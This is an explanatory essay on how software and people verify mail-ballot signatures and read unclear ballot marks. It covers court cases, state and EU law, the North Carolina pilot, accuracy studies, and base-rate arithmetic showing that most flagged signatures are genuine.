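The Wisconsin case concerned COMPAS, the program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors had also accused him of being the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. The judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

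In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings were a trade secret. The company had not disclosed how the program weighed each factor or calculated the score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It replied that he could still see the score, check the 21 questions and answers about his record, and offer other evidence that the score was wrong.

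But the Wisconsin Supreme Court also limited how judges may use COMPAS. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely remain in the community. Any report that contains a score must carry written warnings that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that it needs regular updating. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to consider whether the secrecy violated due process, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, but it declined to hear the case.

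Under the Wisconsin rule, a county could use a secret score to flag envelopes whose signatures deserve a closer look, provided that people decided whether to reject them. The Houston opinion is compatible with this, and cites Loomis as a case in which the score did not determine the outcome.

The rule is harder to apply to ballot envelopes than to sentencing, where a judge weighs many things, including the crime and the defendant's history, and a score can be one factor among several. Signature reviewers decide only whether two signatures match. If they compare the signatures themselves, they have independent evidence, but if they merely confirm the software's "no match", its score has effectively decided the result. The Houston court's disbelief about the "one factor" defence suggests that a judge might look at how often reviewers disagree with the software.

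The written warnings would be easy to copy. A note on the screen could say that most envelopes below the threshold carry genuine signatures, so reviewers would at least know in which direction the software tends to mislead them. A warning that the method is secret is much less useful, because a judge who reads it still doesn't know whether the score is too high, too low or about right.

### Arizona's attempt at a complete ban

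A 2023 Arizona bill would have prohibited any election machine or software containing artificial intelligence or "learning" components, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1565*. It would specifically have barred such software from processing early ballots, checking voters' signed affidavits and adjudicating votes. It would also have removed officials' power to use a voting system experimentally before adopting it.

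The Arizona bill passed the Senate 16 to 13 and the House 31 to 26. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it on 18 April 2023, saying it tried to solve problems the state did not have. Her stated reason did not address whether closed software should ever have the final say.

The Senate tried again in 2024 with SB 1360, which contained the same prohibitions and kept them after a committee amendment. The bill passed the Senate on 21 February, but FastDemocracy's *SB 1360* (2024) lists no action after the bill's second reading in the House six days later.

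Both bills would have banned systems by type of technology, which is a poor proxy for whether the public can inspect them. They would have outlawed even a signature-checking program with public code, published error rates and a readable explanation for every score, but allowed an ordinary ballot scanner with secret code. Neither bill distinguished advice from decisions, so a program that only sorted doubtful envelopes for human review would also have been illegal. A flat ban would spare officials from arguing about how much explanation is enough, but they would still have to argue about which software counts as AI.

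Arizona did enact other changes to signature checking in 2024. According to a State Senate summary, the law set new requirements for the people who compare signatures and let voters show identification instead of having their signatures compared.

### Colorado and California let software accept but not reject

Colorado lets a device accept a voter's signature but requires people to review any signature it can't match. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Verification of signatures*, a county clerk may let an election judge, the state's term for an election worker, use a device to compare signatures. If the device finds a match, the envelope counts as verified and the ballot goes forward, subject to a separate rule on sampling the device's decisions. If it can't find a match, two judges from different parties compare the signatures. The clerk challenges the ballot only if both judges agree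 that the signatures differ. Otherwise, the signatures count as a match.

By requiring both judges to agree before a signature is rejected, the legislature has in effect chosen to protect genuine voters and accept more forgeries among the envelopes that reach this stage. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each judge fails 10% of genuine signatures and passes 30% of forgeries, and that they decide independently. Requiring both to agree reduces the share of genuine signatures rejected from 10% to 1%. But it raises the share of forgeries accepted from 30% to 51%, because a forgery now gets through if either judge is fooled.

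The two judges look at the same signatures at the same time and can influence each other, so their review would probably prevent fewer false rejections than two independent reviews would. The statute also forbids judges to reject a signature solely because the voter used initials or a common nickname.

If a voter whose signature is rejected does not confirm the ballot in time, it goes uncounted and the clerk must send both signatures to the district attorney for investigation. A genuine voter who misses the letter asking for confirmation could therefore lose a vote and be suspected of a crime. That is a strong reason to have people examine the signatures before a low score can have these consequences.

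Colorado's law is close to what the Brennan Center recommends for rejections. It would not meet Austria's standard, because the device can make a final decision to accept and the signature section does not require a county to publish the threshold or the error rates.

In 2026, Colorado legislators considered House Bill 26-1080, which would have had a bipartisan team do the first review of signatures where a clerk doesn't use a device. Under the current system, a single election judge can accept a signature in those places. A House committee approved the bill 10 to 1 in February, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1080* (2026). *Elections and Redistricting* (Syed, 2026) lists it among the bills that legislators postponed indefinitely.

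The Colorado General Assembly's description of the original bill leaves open whether a device could still have replaced the team. If so, a device could have accepted a signature without anyone's approval, even though accepting one by hand would have required two people from different parties. That would be defensible if the device made fewer mistakes than a pair of judges, but legislators would need to see the error rates to know whether it did.

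A broader election bill, House Bill 26-1113, did become law when the governor signed it on 1 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CO HB1113* (2026). The Senate-amended version changes the signature section only in how clerks deliver late letters to voters, and it does not change the roles of the device or the judges.

California also lets software accept a signature but not reject one. Under the state's Elections Code, officials must presume that the signature on the envelope is the voter's, and it need not match exactly. Officials may use signature verification technology, but if it fails to find a match, they must examine the signatures themselves. They can reject a signature only if two officials find beyond a reasonable doubt that it differs in multiple, significant and obvious respects from every signature in the voter's record.

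California holds its reviewers to the standard for criminal convictions, "beyond a reasonable doubt," so they must be very sure. Colorado sets no comparable standard but requires the two reviewers to come from different parties. A state could easily combine the two rules. California's presumption is harder to build into software, because it suggests a lenient threshold without fixing a number.

California's Elections Code lets a county use software to accept the signature on a ballot envelope without human review, but not to reject it. This helps explain VentureBeat's 2020 reference to counties that matched signatures without human review.

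### Georgia's ban on codes that voters cannot read

Georgia's legislators dealt with a different kind of closed record. Most of the state's in-person voters make their choices on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper ballot that shows those choices in words and in a QR code. The scanner counts the QR code, so voters, who can read only the words, have to trust that the two match.

A 2024 Georgia law, Senate Bill 189, banned the use of QR codes, barcodes and other machine coding to count ballots, effective 1 July 2026. The ACLU of Georgia (2026) says the law requires officials to count the text that people can read. The group adds that the law came without funding or clear guidance, and that county officials called the timetable unrealistic.

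Georgia did not replace its machines in time. *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026) reported that legislators passed a delay in a special session on 23 June. Governor Brian Kemp signed it two days later, according to Ballotpedia's *Georgia enacts legislation extending voting machine deadline* (2026). The ban now takes effect on 1 January 2028, and Capitol Beat reported that the new law makes legislators, instead of the secretary of state, responsible for recommending a replacement system. The law also requires hand recounts in certain races.

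Some of the opposition to the machines came from President Trump and his allies, who alleged that the machines had changed votes in 2020. Fortune (2026) notes that no evidence supports this. Trump also tried to ban most uses of barcodes in vote counting nationwide through a March 2025 executive order, but a federal judge blocked that provision after Washington State sued. The German judgment shows that the case for a readable record doesn't depend on the 2020 allegations.

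The German court would accept a readable record used only for a later recount, while Georgia's law goes further and requires the first count to use it too. Like the German court, Georgia regulates the record but not the program that reads it. A scanner that reads printed words needs text-recognition software, much of which now uses neural networks. Replacing QR codes with printed words could therefore make the result easier for voters to check but also bring more AI into the count, which Arizona's bill would have prohibited.

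This approach does little for signature software, because voters can already read their own signatures but can't see how the program judged them. States that want to ban closed systems can still learn from the delay that a deadline achieves little if nobody has paid for the alternative. Georgia needed new voting equipment, whereas a county that stopped using signature software would mainly need more staff and time.

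### What European Union law would cover

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. One category covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. An ordinary reading would probably leave ballot validation out, because signature-checking software is not intended to influence the outcome, even though deciding which ballots count can affect it, and because the recital that explains the category describes a concern with outside interference in the right to vote.

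The Act's section on biometrics probably doesn't cover signature-verification software either. Even if a signature counts as biometric data, the high-risk list excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, which fairly describes signature verification. If a court still treated the software as high-risk, the duties would include human oversight, record-keeping and appropriate accuracy, and a rejected voter could ask for a meaningful explanation of the software's role in the decision. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for this group of systems until December 2027.

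The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, is more likely to apply. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Bulgarian case about filming vote counts that the regulation covers the organisation of elections. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A machine's final rejection of a ballot seems to be such a decision.

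One exception to this right allows automated decisions if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A member state could therefore pass a law letting software reject ballot envelopes, but it would have to protect voters, most obviously by letting them have a person review the decision.

Adding a person to the process would not necessarily avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a signature score that election workers nearly always follow. The Houston court similarly refused to believe that the teachers' scores were only one factor.

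In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh that claim against the person's rights. The required explanation comes close to the non-technical one that Lazar wants officials to give.

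These rights belong to the person whose data the software processed, so a candidate or observer can't use them to question the software's decision to accept a ballot. They would rarely help with unclear marks either, because the ballot is normally anonymous by the time the software reads them.

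## Controlled tests of machines on signatures and ballot marks

Legislators wrote most of these rules with little public evidence of how often signature software makes mistakes. In North Carolina, however, a 2023 law required the state to test the software on mail ballots from the 2024 primary and report the results to the General Assembly.

### The North Carolina pilot

The North Carolina State Board of Elections (2024) ran the pilot in ten counties (Bertie, Cherokee, Durham, Halifax, Henderson, Jones, Montgomery, Pamlico, Rowan and Wilkes) and announced that the pilot would not affect whether any ballot counted. The primary was in March, but the board told legislators in April that its first search for a vendor had failed. The pilot ran late, and the scanners didn't arrive until June, so the counties tested the software on envelopes from an election that was already over.

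The software compared the signature on each envelope with one on file, usually the voter's most recent, and every county used the same match setting. Nobody reviewed the signatures it matched. The rest were meant to go to the county's board of elections, whose members compared signatures at a public meeting. Brinson Bell, the state's elections director at the time, told the boards to presume that the voter had signed. They could reject a signature only under a standard much like California's, and only if nothing could reasonably explain the differences.

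The software failed to match 239 of 2,235 signatures, or 10.7%, Carolina Public Press reported. After manual review, only six remained unmatched, so reviewers overturned about 97% of the software's flags.

Most of those 233 reversals were probably right. North Carolina voters also need witnesses and must enclose a copy of their photo identification or a form explaining why they can't, so a forger would have had to fake much more than a signature. But the boards could look at every signature on file and any on the voter's identification, and had instructions to excuse differences, while the software had one reference signature and a fixed threshold. Some of the 97% therefore reflects different rules and evidence rather than skill.

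The Durham County Board of Elections' *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record how the board judged signatures in the pilot. Durham scanned 894 envelopes, and 65 reached the board. Its five members accepted 58 of these in a single unanimous vote, then reviewed the other seven one by one, accepting five and rejecting two. They disagreed about three of the seven, rejecting one envelope by a vote of 3 to 2 and accepting another by the same margin. For those two envelopes, one changed vote would have reversed the answer that the pilot treated as correct when judging the software.

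The pilot was more useful for finding out why matches failed. In Rowan County, the software flagged 24 of 308 envelopes, and staff thought all but one of those signatures matched. The voters who needed a second review were 67 years old on average. Sharon Main, the county's elections director, said their writing still resembled the signatures on file but was "shakier or more sideways." That suggests age was a cause. However, people who vote by mail tend to be older anyway, and 67 means little without the average age of all 308 voters.

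Poor reference signatures were another cause. Most registration signatures in North Carolina were written with a stylus at motor vehicle offices. Brinson Bell warned that these can look pixelated and bolder than ink, and may be incomplete. Voters who request a ballot online sign with a mouse or a finger, and visually impaired voters may type their names, which leaves a program no handwriting to compare with the signature on the envelope.

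People also have trouble matching signatures made with a stylus. Votebeat (2024) described an Arizona voter who learned weeks later that officials had rejected his ballot after comparing the signature on his envelope with an electronic scribble on file.

Other failures in the pilot were unrelated to the voter's usual handwriting. Some people wrote outside the small signature box, which complicated the analysis, and the scanners had trouble reading barcodes. Counties could fix several of these problems without changing the comparison program, for instance by printing a bigger box or asking voters for a new signature on paper.

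The pilot cost more than $450,000, mostly for equipment. In Durham it took 80 staff hours, or over five minutes per envelope. Reuters' *Bleary-eyed U.S. election officials turn to signature-verifying software in mail-in surge* put a worker's speed at two or three signatures a minute and the software's at 1,000. Much of Durham's time presumably went on setting up the system and looking up old signatures, so a second attempt should be quicker. Jay DeLancy, who runs the Voter Integrity Project, had recommended signature software to legislators in 2018. After reading the pilot's results, he decided it wouldn't work for elections.

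The pilot shows almost nothing about how well the software detects forgeries, because nobody rechecked the 1,996 signatures it matched or added known forgeries to test it. The software accepted 89% of envelopes, compared with 20 to 25% in Clark County, so North Carolina may well have used a far more lenient threshold. According to VentureBeat, the US Election Assistance Commission, which advises election offices, recommends accepting only nearly perfect matches but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

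Without a test, officials mostly find wrong acceptances by luck. Only one official could point Reuters to a mistake by the software, which had matched the word "deceased" to the signature of an Oregon voter named Denise.

A county could test the machine without much difficulty by asking volunteers to forge 300 signatures, with the owners' permission, and running the forgeries through it. If the machine accepted none, the county could be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of forgeries of that quality.

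### What laboratory scores leave out

In a laboratory, researchers know who wrote each signature, so they can measure both kinds of error. Their results vary widely. VentureBeat's 2020 article mentioned a Taiwanese study in which a program was between 94.37% and 99.96% accurate. It also cited a broader paper in which accuracy ranged from 74.3% for a program trained on samples from 1,000 writers to 96.7% for one trained on samples from 657.

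These two sets of figures probably don't measure the same thing. The broader paper reported "identification rates", which normally means how often a program picks the right writer out of a group, a harder task than deciding whether two signatures match. All these scores are also at least six years old, so they are better evidence of how much results can vary than of what current software can do.

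Results also depend on what the researchers use as forgeries. Sometimes the forgery is another person's ordinary signature, which is easy to tell from the voter's. A harder test uses forgers who know the voter's name but have never seen the signature, and the hardest uses people who have practised copying it. All three could occur in an election. A stranger who steals a ballot from a mailbox may know only the name on the envelope, while a husband who signs for his wife has probably seen her signature for years. A county can't learn from a single accuracy figure which kinds of forgery its software would catch.

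Experiments on people raise similar problems. The League of Women Voters of Ohio's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020), filed in a lawsuit over Ohio's signature checks, cited a study in which laypeople wrongly rejected more than 26% of genuine signatures, over 3.5 times the error rate of trained forensic examiners. The figures match a 2001 experiment by Moshe Kam and colleagues, who gave laypeople and examiners six known signatures by one person and asked them to judge six others. The examiners wrongly rejected about 7% of genuine signatures. They accepted 0.5% of forgeries, while laypeople accepted about 6.5%.

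Election workers' training is closer to a layperson's than to a forensic examiner's. Forensic examiners typically train for two to three years, while even the most thorough courses for election officials last about eight hours, according to All Voting is Local's *Signed, Sealed, Delivered—Then Discarded*.

Yet election workers can't be rejecting anything close to 26% of genuine signatures. Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2024* counts 584,463 rejected mail ballots in that year's general election, 1.2% of the total, and attributes 40.7% of the rejections to mismatched signatures. That is about 238,000 ballots, or roughly one in 200 mail ballots. Some voters will have fixed a mismatch before the deadline, and not every state compares signatures, but these factors seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

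A better explanation may be that people in an experiment know they are looking for forgeries, while election workers expect genuine voters and are often told to give them the benefit of the doubt. How election workers judge signatures also differs substantially from place to place, according to Space Coast Daily's *New Research Highlights Challenges in Validating Vote-By-Mail Ballots* (2026), so there is no single human error rate to compare software against.

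Laboratory scores for signature-matching software may not carry over to ballot envelopes. In a typical test, people sign with a pen on paper, often many times in one sitting, and researchers scan all the samples in the same way. An election office may have to compare the signature on an envelope with one made with a stylus ten years earlier.

The number of reference signatures matters too. Experts told ProPublica that forensic specialists and banks typically compare a signature with several others. North Carolina's software used one. Researchers know which signatures in their data are genuine, so they can choose the threshold that works best on that data, while a county has to choose one without knowing how its voters' signatures will score.

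Some signatures may contain little detail for software to compare. An ACLU official told VentureBeat that mistakes are more common on signatures with few turning points and intersections, which puts people with short names at a disadvantage. This disadvantage won't show in a test's overall score if most of the people tested have longer names.

### General-purpose models

Counties have so far bought programs built to compare signatures, but general-purpose AI models can also compare images. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that the FBI, as part of the Trump administration's reinvestigation of the 2020 election, had explored using AI to compare signatures on tens of thousands of ballot envelopes it had seized from Fulton County, Georgia. The bureau had considered commercial products such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. An independent monitor and the States United Democracy Center had already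 concluded that activists' claims about signature checking in the county were false.

Linton Mohammed, a forensic document examiner who had been an expert witness in the Ohio lawsuit, doubted that AI could do the job, because signatures vary in a way that DNA and fingerprints don't. David Gerber of Parascript was much more enthusiastic about his own company's technology, but agreed that nonspecialised software was unlikely to be accurate enough. Both work in businesses that such a model might replace. They may still be right, but a test would be better evidence than their opinions.

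The available test, *Vision-Language Model Based Handwriting Verification* (Chauhan, Satbhai and colleagues, 2024), examined whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, could tell if handwriting samples came from the same person. It was right 70% of the time. PaliGemma, a Google model given further training for the task, reached 71%, and ResNet-18, a small neural network for images, reached 84%. The samples were of the handwritten word "and", which is a poor substitute for a signature. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so its score doesn't show what a current model could do.

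Chauhan and colleagues had good reason to try these models, because the models can explain their answers in words. An election office could give such an explanation to a voter whose ballot was rejected, whereas ResNet-18 produces only a result. In this test, though, the model that gave reasons was less accurate than ResNet-18. Rudin's doubts about explanations added after a decision would also apply to those reasons.

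A better model may not help, because two hurried signatures made years apart may not contain enough information to show who wrote them. ProPublica reviewed internal communications suggesting that the FBI would compare each envelope only with the voter's registration form, although a source said it might add other records. Max Palmer, a Boston University professor who has studied signature matching on mail ballots, wasn't sure that the material contained "enough signal" to do better.

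### Why most flagged signatures are genuine

Because forgeries are rare, most flagged signatures are genuine, as in the earlier example of a county choosing a threshold. Suppose a state receives one million envelopes, 100 of them with forged signatures. Its software wrongly rejects 10% of genuine signatures, close to North Carolina's rate, and wrongly accepts 5% of forgeries. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

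| Signature | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine | 899,910 | 99,990 | 999,900 |
| Forged | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 899,915 | 100,085 | 1,000,000 |

The software catches 95 of the 100 forgeries, but fewer than one in 1,000 of the envelopes it flags has a forged signature.

Write *q* for the share of all signatures that are forged, *r* for the false rejection rate and *a* for the false acceptance rate. The probability that a flagged signature is forged is then:

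(1 − *a*)*q* / [(1 − *a*)*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)]

In this example, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.0095%, or one genuine signature in roughly 10,500, for half the flagged signatures to be forgeries. The best laboratory accuracy in VentureBeat's article is 99.96%, which is an error rate of 0.04%. If that were the false rejection rate, the software would still flag about 400 genuine signatures along with the 95 forgeries.

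Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such software. In this example, a program that accepted every envelope without comparing anything would be right 99.99% of the time, because it would never reject a genuine voter and would have very few forgeries to miss. The software in the table is right only 90% of the time. The rarity of forgeries also makes the software's acceptances look more reliable than they are. Only five of the 899,915 signatures it accepts are forged, but there were only 100 forgeries in total.

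Human review reduces the number of wrong rejections, but they can still outnumber the forgeries caught. If reviewers cleared 97.5% of the genuine signatures that the software flagged, roughly the share of all flags that people cleared in North Carolina, they would still reject about 2,500 genuine signatures. That is about 26 for each forgery, even if the reviewers caught all 95 forgeries.

The Ohio lawsuit produced a similar estimate for people working without software. The plaintiffs' expert, Alex Street, estimated that officials rejected 32 valid ballots for every invalid one, so a ballot rejected for its signature would have a 97% chance of being valid. He based this on a high rate of mistakes by non-experts and a low rate of fraud. He had to estimate the figure because nobody had established who signed each rejected envelope.

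Street's estimate is a proportion, and few Ohio ballots were involved. In the 2016 general election, when about 1.2 million Ohioans voted by mail, the state reported 324 ballots rejected for mismatched signatures. At Street's ratio, about 10 would have been invalid and about 314 valid.

Such ratios depend heavily on how much forgery one assumes. In the example above, the software flags more than 1,000 genuine signatures for each forgery it catches. With the same error rates, that number would fall to 32 if about 3,300 of the million signatures were forged instead of 100. A critic who thinks forgery is common will therefore calculate a very different ratio for the same software, and we can't tell from its error rates alone who is right.

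A federal judge denied the Ohio challenge in September 2020, Good Morning America reported. He called the process a "moderate burden" and said that voters had other options if officials rejected their ballots. The ruling neither confirmed nor disproved the estimate.

*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* (2026) cites later work by Street for the claim that more than 80% of rejected signatures are genuine. At that rate, Washington State, which votes entirely by mail, would have wrongly rejected more than 100,000 ballots between 2019 and 2024. This total is a projection, and it would change if Washington's officials were more or less accurate at judging signatures than the estimate assumes.

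Flags are more often right when invalid signatures are common. Arizona lawyers have used software to find bad signatures on petitions. These signatures can be invalid for reasons besides forgery, such as the signer not being registered. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that 77 of 103 challenges were baseless in one case and that 449 of 820 challenged signatures were valid in another. Challengers dropped four lawsuits that relied on the software. Still, about a quarter of the challenges in the first case and nearly half in the second held up when checked, compared with 2.5% of the flags in North Carolina.

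### Reading unclear marks

Reading a ballot is easier because most voters fill in the oval properly. A conventional scanner often has two darkness settings. It might treat an oval less than 10% dark as blank and one more than 30% dark as a vote, and send anything in between to human adjudication. Moving the settings further apart gives people more marks to check but leaves fewer doubtful ones for the scanner to decide alone.

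The darkness of an oval is not a reliable measure of what a voter meant. A thin tick might cover only 8% of the oval, so the scanner would record no vote under these illustrative settings. A voter who circles a candidate's name may leave the oval blank. Someone who fills in the wrong oval, crosses it out and fills in another leaves two dark ovals, which the scanner treats as an overvote even though a person can easily see the correction.

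These mistakes are easier to catch in overvotes than in blank contests. An election office can send every overvote to a person because there are relatively few. Blank contests are much more common, since many voters skip the less prominent offices, so checking them all for faint ticks and circled names would take far longer.

A trained classifier can use the shape of a mark as well as its darkness. In a paper for E-Vote-ID 2021, a conference on electronic voting, Sameer Barretto, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues trained a neural network on different styles of mark from a large collection of voted ballots. The network was more accurate than a simple darkness threshold and left far fewer ballots for people to adjudicate.

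That would save an election office a lot of work, but software would then make the final decision on more of the difficult marks. Voters could no longer learn the rule by asking how dark an oval has to be. A county could keep the rule simple by using the neural network only to find marks that the scanner might have misread, and having people decide what those marks mean. This would take more staff time than letting the network decide, but it could catch faint votes that a conventional scanner would never send to a person for review.

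The meaning of a mark can also depend on the rest of the ballot. If a voter ticks one candidate in every contest, each tick is probably a vote. A lone tick on a ballot with otherwise filled ovals is more doubtful. A classifier that examines one oval at a time can't make this distinction. A current general-purpose model could examine the whole page, and might read a note such as "I meant the other one." It would be worth testing such a model against officials' decisions on old ballots before anyone used it in an election.

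A test on ballot marks would be easier to run than one on signatures because the relevant evidence is on the ballot, whereas judging a signature test requires knowing who actually signed. A county could take 1,000 unclear marks that software had already read and ask a bipartisan panel to judge them without seeing the software's answers. Comparing the two sets of readings would give the software's error rate and show whether its mistakes favoured one candidate. Panel members might disagree about some marks, but observers could look at the same ballots and apply the same rule.

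Paper ballots also let officials correct the count. They can add a valid vote that software treated as blank or subtract a vote it counted from a stray mark. They cannot make a similar correction for a wrongly accepted envelope.

In 2020, Antrim County, Michigan, first reported results for president and other contests that were wrong by up to several thousand votes, and it restated them four times over the next three weeks, according to a forensic report for the Michigan Secretary of State. The errors arose because officials had changed some ballot designs without updating all the scanners, so the case is not evidence about how machines read unclear marks. But a countywide hand count of the paper ballots confirmed the corrected presidential result, and the people counting didn't have to understand the software.

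A recheck works only if people examine the paper ballots. A scratch or dirt on a scanner can put a line through every image it makes, and anyone who reviews only the images will see the same false marks that the software processed. Election offices also need a record of which unclear marks the software decided, or reviewers would have to search every ballot to find them.

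## What records show where signature software has been used

A county that uses signature software in a real election knows how many signatures the software accepted and how many ballots officials rejected, but it rarely knows who signed each envelope. Neither number is an error rate, though people on both sides of the argument treat them as evidence of how well the software works.

### Comparing counties in California

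California looks like a good place to study the software because some of its counties use it and others don't. In the fall of 2019, 15 Stanford students set out to interview election officials from 33 of the state's 58 counties, according to Stanford Law School's *Your Vote, Your Signature*. A recent state law had required counties to tell voters about a mismatched signature and let them fix it. The resulting report, *Signature Verification and Mail Ballots* (Arjon, Bloomgarden and colleagues, 2020), aimed to explain how counties checked signatures and contacted voters afterwards.

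Interviews can establish a county's procedure, such as whether anyone looks at an envelope after the software fails to match it. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy. A researcher could compare rejection rates in counties with and without software, but those counties differ in other ways. Large counties have the most to gain from buying software, and they may have more young voters or less time for each envelope. Some offices try harder than others to reach voters, which affects how many mismatches end in rejection. Where people review every flagged envelope, the rejection rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are.

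Comparing a county's rejection rates before and after it adopted signature software doesn't show whether the software changed them, because a county that adopted it in 2020 might well have seen its rate fall anyway. Reuters found that at least seven counties adopted the software that year. According to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project, 20 of the 23 states that reported figures rejected a smaller share of mail ballots in November 2020 than in 2016. The project suggested that better voter education and fewer obstacles to mail voting were part of the reason.

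The share of signatures that software accepts is also hard to interpret. Parascript told Reuters that this share varies with envelope design, scanning equipment and the quality of each county's signature records. In Adams County, Colorado, it jumped after the county put a box around the signature. Lowering the software's threshold for accepting a signature would also have raised the share, so an outsider who saw only the acceptance figures couldn't have told which change the county had made.

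A list of proposals published by the California State Senate calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, to test the accuracy and bias of the signature programs that California counties often use. The institute ran similar tests on face recognition software in 2019.

### Clark County's machine in court

Clark County bought a sorting machine called Agilis because of the pandemic, and in 2020 it was the only Nevada county to use one. Shortly before the general election, the Trump campaign, the Nevada Republican Party and a voter named Fred Kraus asked a state court to stop its use. They worried that the machine accepted bad ballots, whereas Austria worries mostly about machines that reject good ones. The plaintiffs said the county had set Agilis too leniently and that it should have accepted fewer signatures, according to Gigafact's *Did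 Clark County, Nevada use a defective signature-matching computer system* (2022).

At the setting the county used, the Agilis machine accepted about 30% of signatures and left the other 70% to trained election workers. These figures come from *Declaration of Gregory L. Zunino in Support of Opposition* (Zunino, 2020), by a state lawyer who defended the machine. County officials testified that the machine had tested well at this setting.

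Judge James Wilson heard a day of evidence in the case, Kraus v. Cegavske, and ruled against the plaintiffs. He found that they offered no evidence of "any fraudulent ballot being validated or any valid ballot invalidated" because of the machine, according to the DNC and Nevada State Democratic Party's *Motion to Intervene as Defendants* (2020), filed in a later lawsuit. His order noted that the county had used the same setup in the June primary and that staff had tested the machine by matching signatures themselves, Top Class Actions reported. He also found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of personal harm required to sue.

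On Election Day the Nevada Supreme Court refused to halt the Agilis machine while it considered an appeal. Soon afterwards the campaign agreed to a settlement that left Agilis in use. The campaign would drop the appeal, and in return the county would give observers a better view of workers copying damaged ballots onto clean ones, The Nevada Independent reported.

Federal judge Andrew Gordon rejected a similar request that week. Jill Stokke, a Clark County voter, said someone else had cast her mail ballot, and her lawyer argued that the machine was letting through fraudulent votes. The Nevada Independent reported that Gordon saw "little to no evidence" that the machine was wrongly accepting other people's signatures.

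Zunino told the federal court that testimony in the Kraus case had shown Agilis to be highly reliable. This seems too strong. Wilson found that the plaintiffs hadn't proved any mistakes, but a mistake would have been very hard to prove. If the machine accepts a forged signature, the voter may never find out, and the county has little reason to look at the envelope again outside an audit. The county's own test checks whether workers comparing signatures by hand reach the same answer as the machine. They may both be wrong, so the test measures only agreement unless the workers already know who signed.

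The plaintiffs' question about the setting was still fair. By 2024 the machine was typically accepting 20 to 25% of envelopes. The county may have made the setting stricter, its reference signatures may have grown older, or the mix of voters may have changed. Wilson's order referred to a setting, so the machine evidently had some kind of cutoff. Hill reported in 2024 that signatures don't need to reach a specific percentage of similarity, which could be literally true, since a program's score need not be a percentage. The public still needs to know how many mistakes the machine makes at its cutoff.

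Clark County's total of rejected ballots wouldn't be enough to answer this question for 2024 or any other year. The total could rise because the people who review unmatched envelopes became stricter or because fewer voters responded to the county's letters, even if the software had not changed.

### How often people reject signatures in Washington

Any case for keeping machines from making these decisions depends partly on how well people make them. Washington State has unusually good records on this because it votes entirely by mail and publishes the final status of each ballot. State rules allow approved signature software, so people may not have made every decision, but researchers describe a process that relies on county staff to compare signatures.

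*Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* (Allard, Wright and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 24 million ballots from the primaries and general elections of 2020 to 2024. Counties challenged 1.6% of them because the signature was missing or didn't match. After some voters fixed the problem, counties rejected about 0.5% of all ballots for a mismatch. *Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate in general elections ranged from 0.4% in 2021 and 2023 to 0.8% in 2022.

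The software in North Carolina's pilot failed to match 10.7% of signatures, more than six times the share of ballots that Washington's counties challenged, even though Washington's figure includes unsigned envelopes. The two states' envelopes and reference signatures differ, and a more lenient threshold would have narrowed the gap. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to let software reject ballots at a threshold chosen to flag doubtful envelopes for human review.

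But people are far from consistent. In the 2020 general election, rejection rates ranged from 0.02% in Columbia County to 1.5% in Franklin County, according to American Democracy Minute's *Washington State 2022 Audit of Rejected Mail Ballots Offers Valuable Insights* (2025). Those figures are unadjusted, and Columbia County is tiny. The Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) adjusted for age, race, education and income and still estimated that some counties were four to seven times more likely than others to reject a ballot. The analysis left out late ballots, so most of the rejections it covered were for signature problems.

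The auditor's staff also rechecked a random sample of more than 7,200 signatures. They agreed with the counties 98.7% of the time, but noticed that counties with low rejection rates seemed more willing to accept less conclusive signatures. In effect, each office applies its own unwritten threshold. This makes the California comparison even harder, because differences this large can arise between counties that all rely on people.

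The 98.7% figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because counties accept almost every ballot. On an ordinary batch of envelopes, a reviewer who accepted every signature without looking would also agree with the counties nearly all the time. The important figure is how often the auditor's staff disagreed with the counties about rejected signatures.

### Who loses a ballot, and why

Young voters have their ballots rejected most often. Allard and colleagues found that Washington counties rejected roughly 4% of ballots from voters aged 18 to 25 between 2020 and 2024, compared with less than 1% from voters aged 66 or over. These figures include ballots rejected for being late, but younger voters were also much more likely to have a signature judged a mismatch. Their signatures may still be changing, and some have hardly signed anything since they got a driver's licence.

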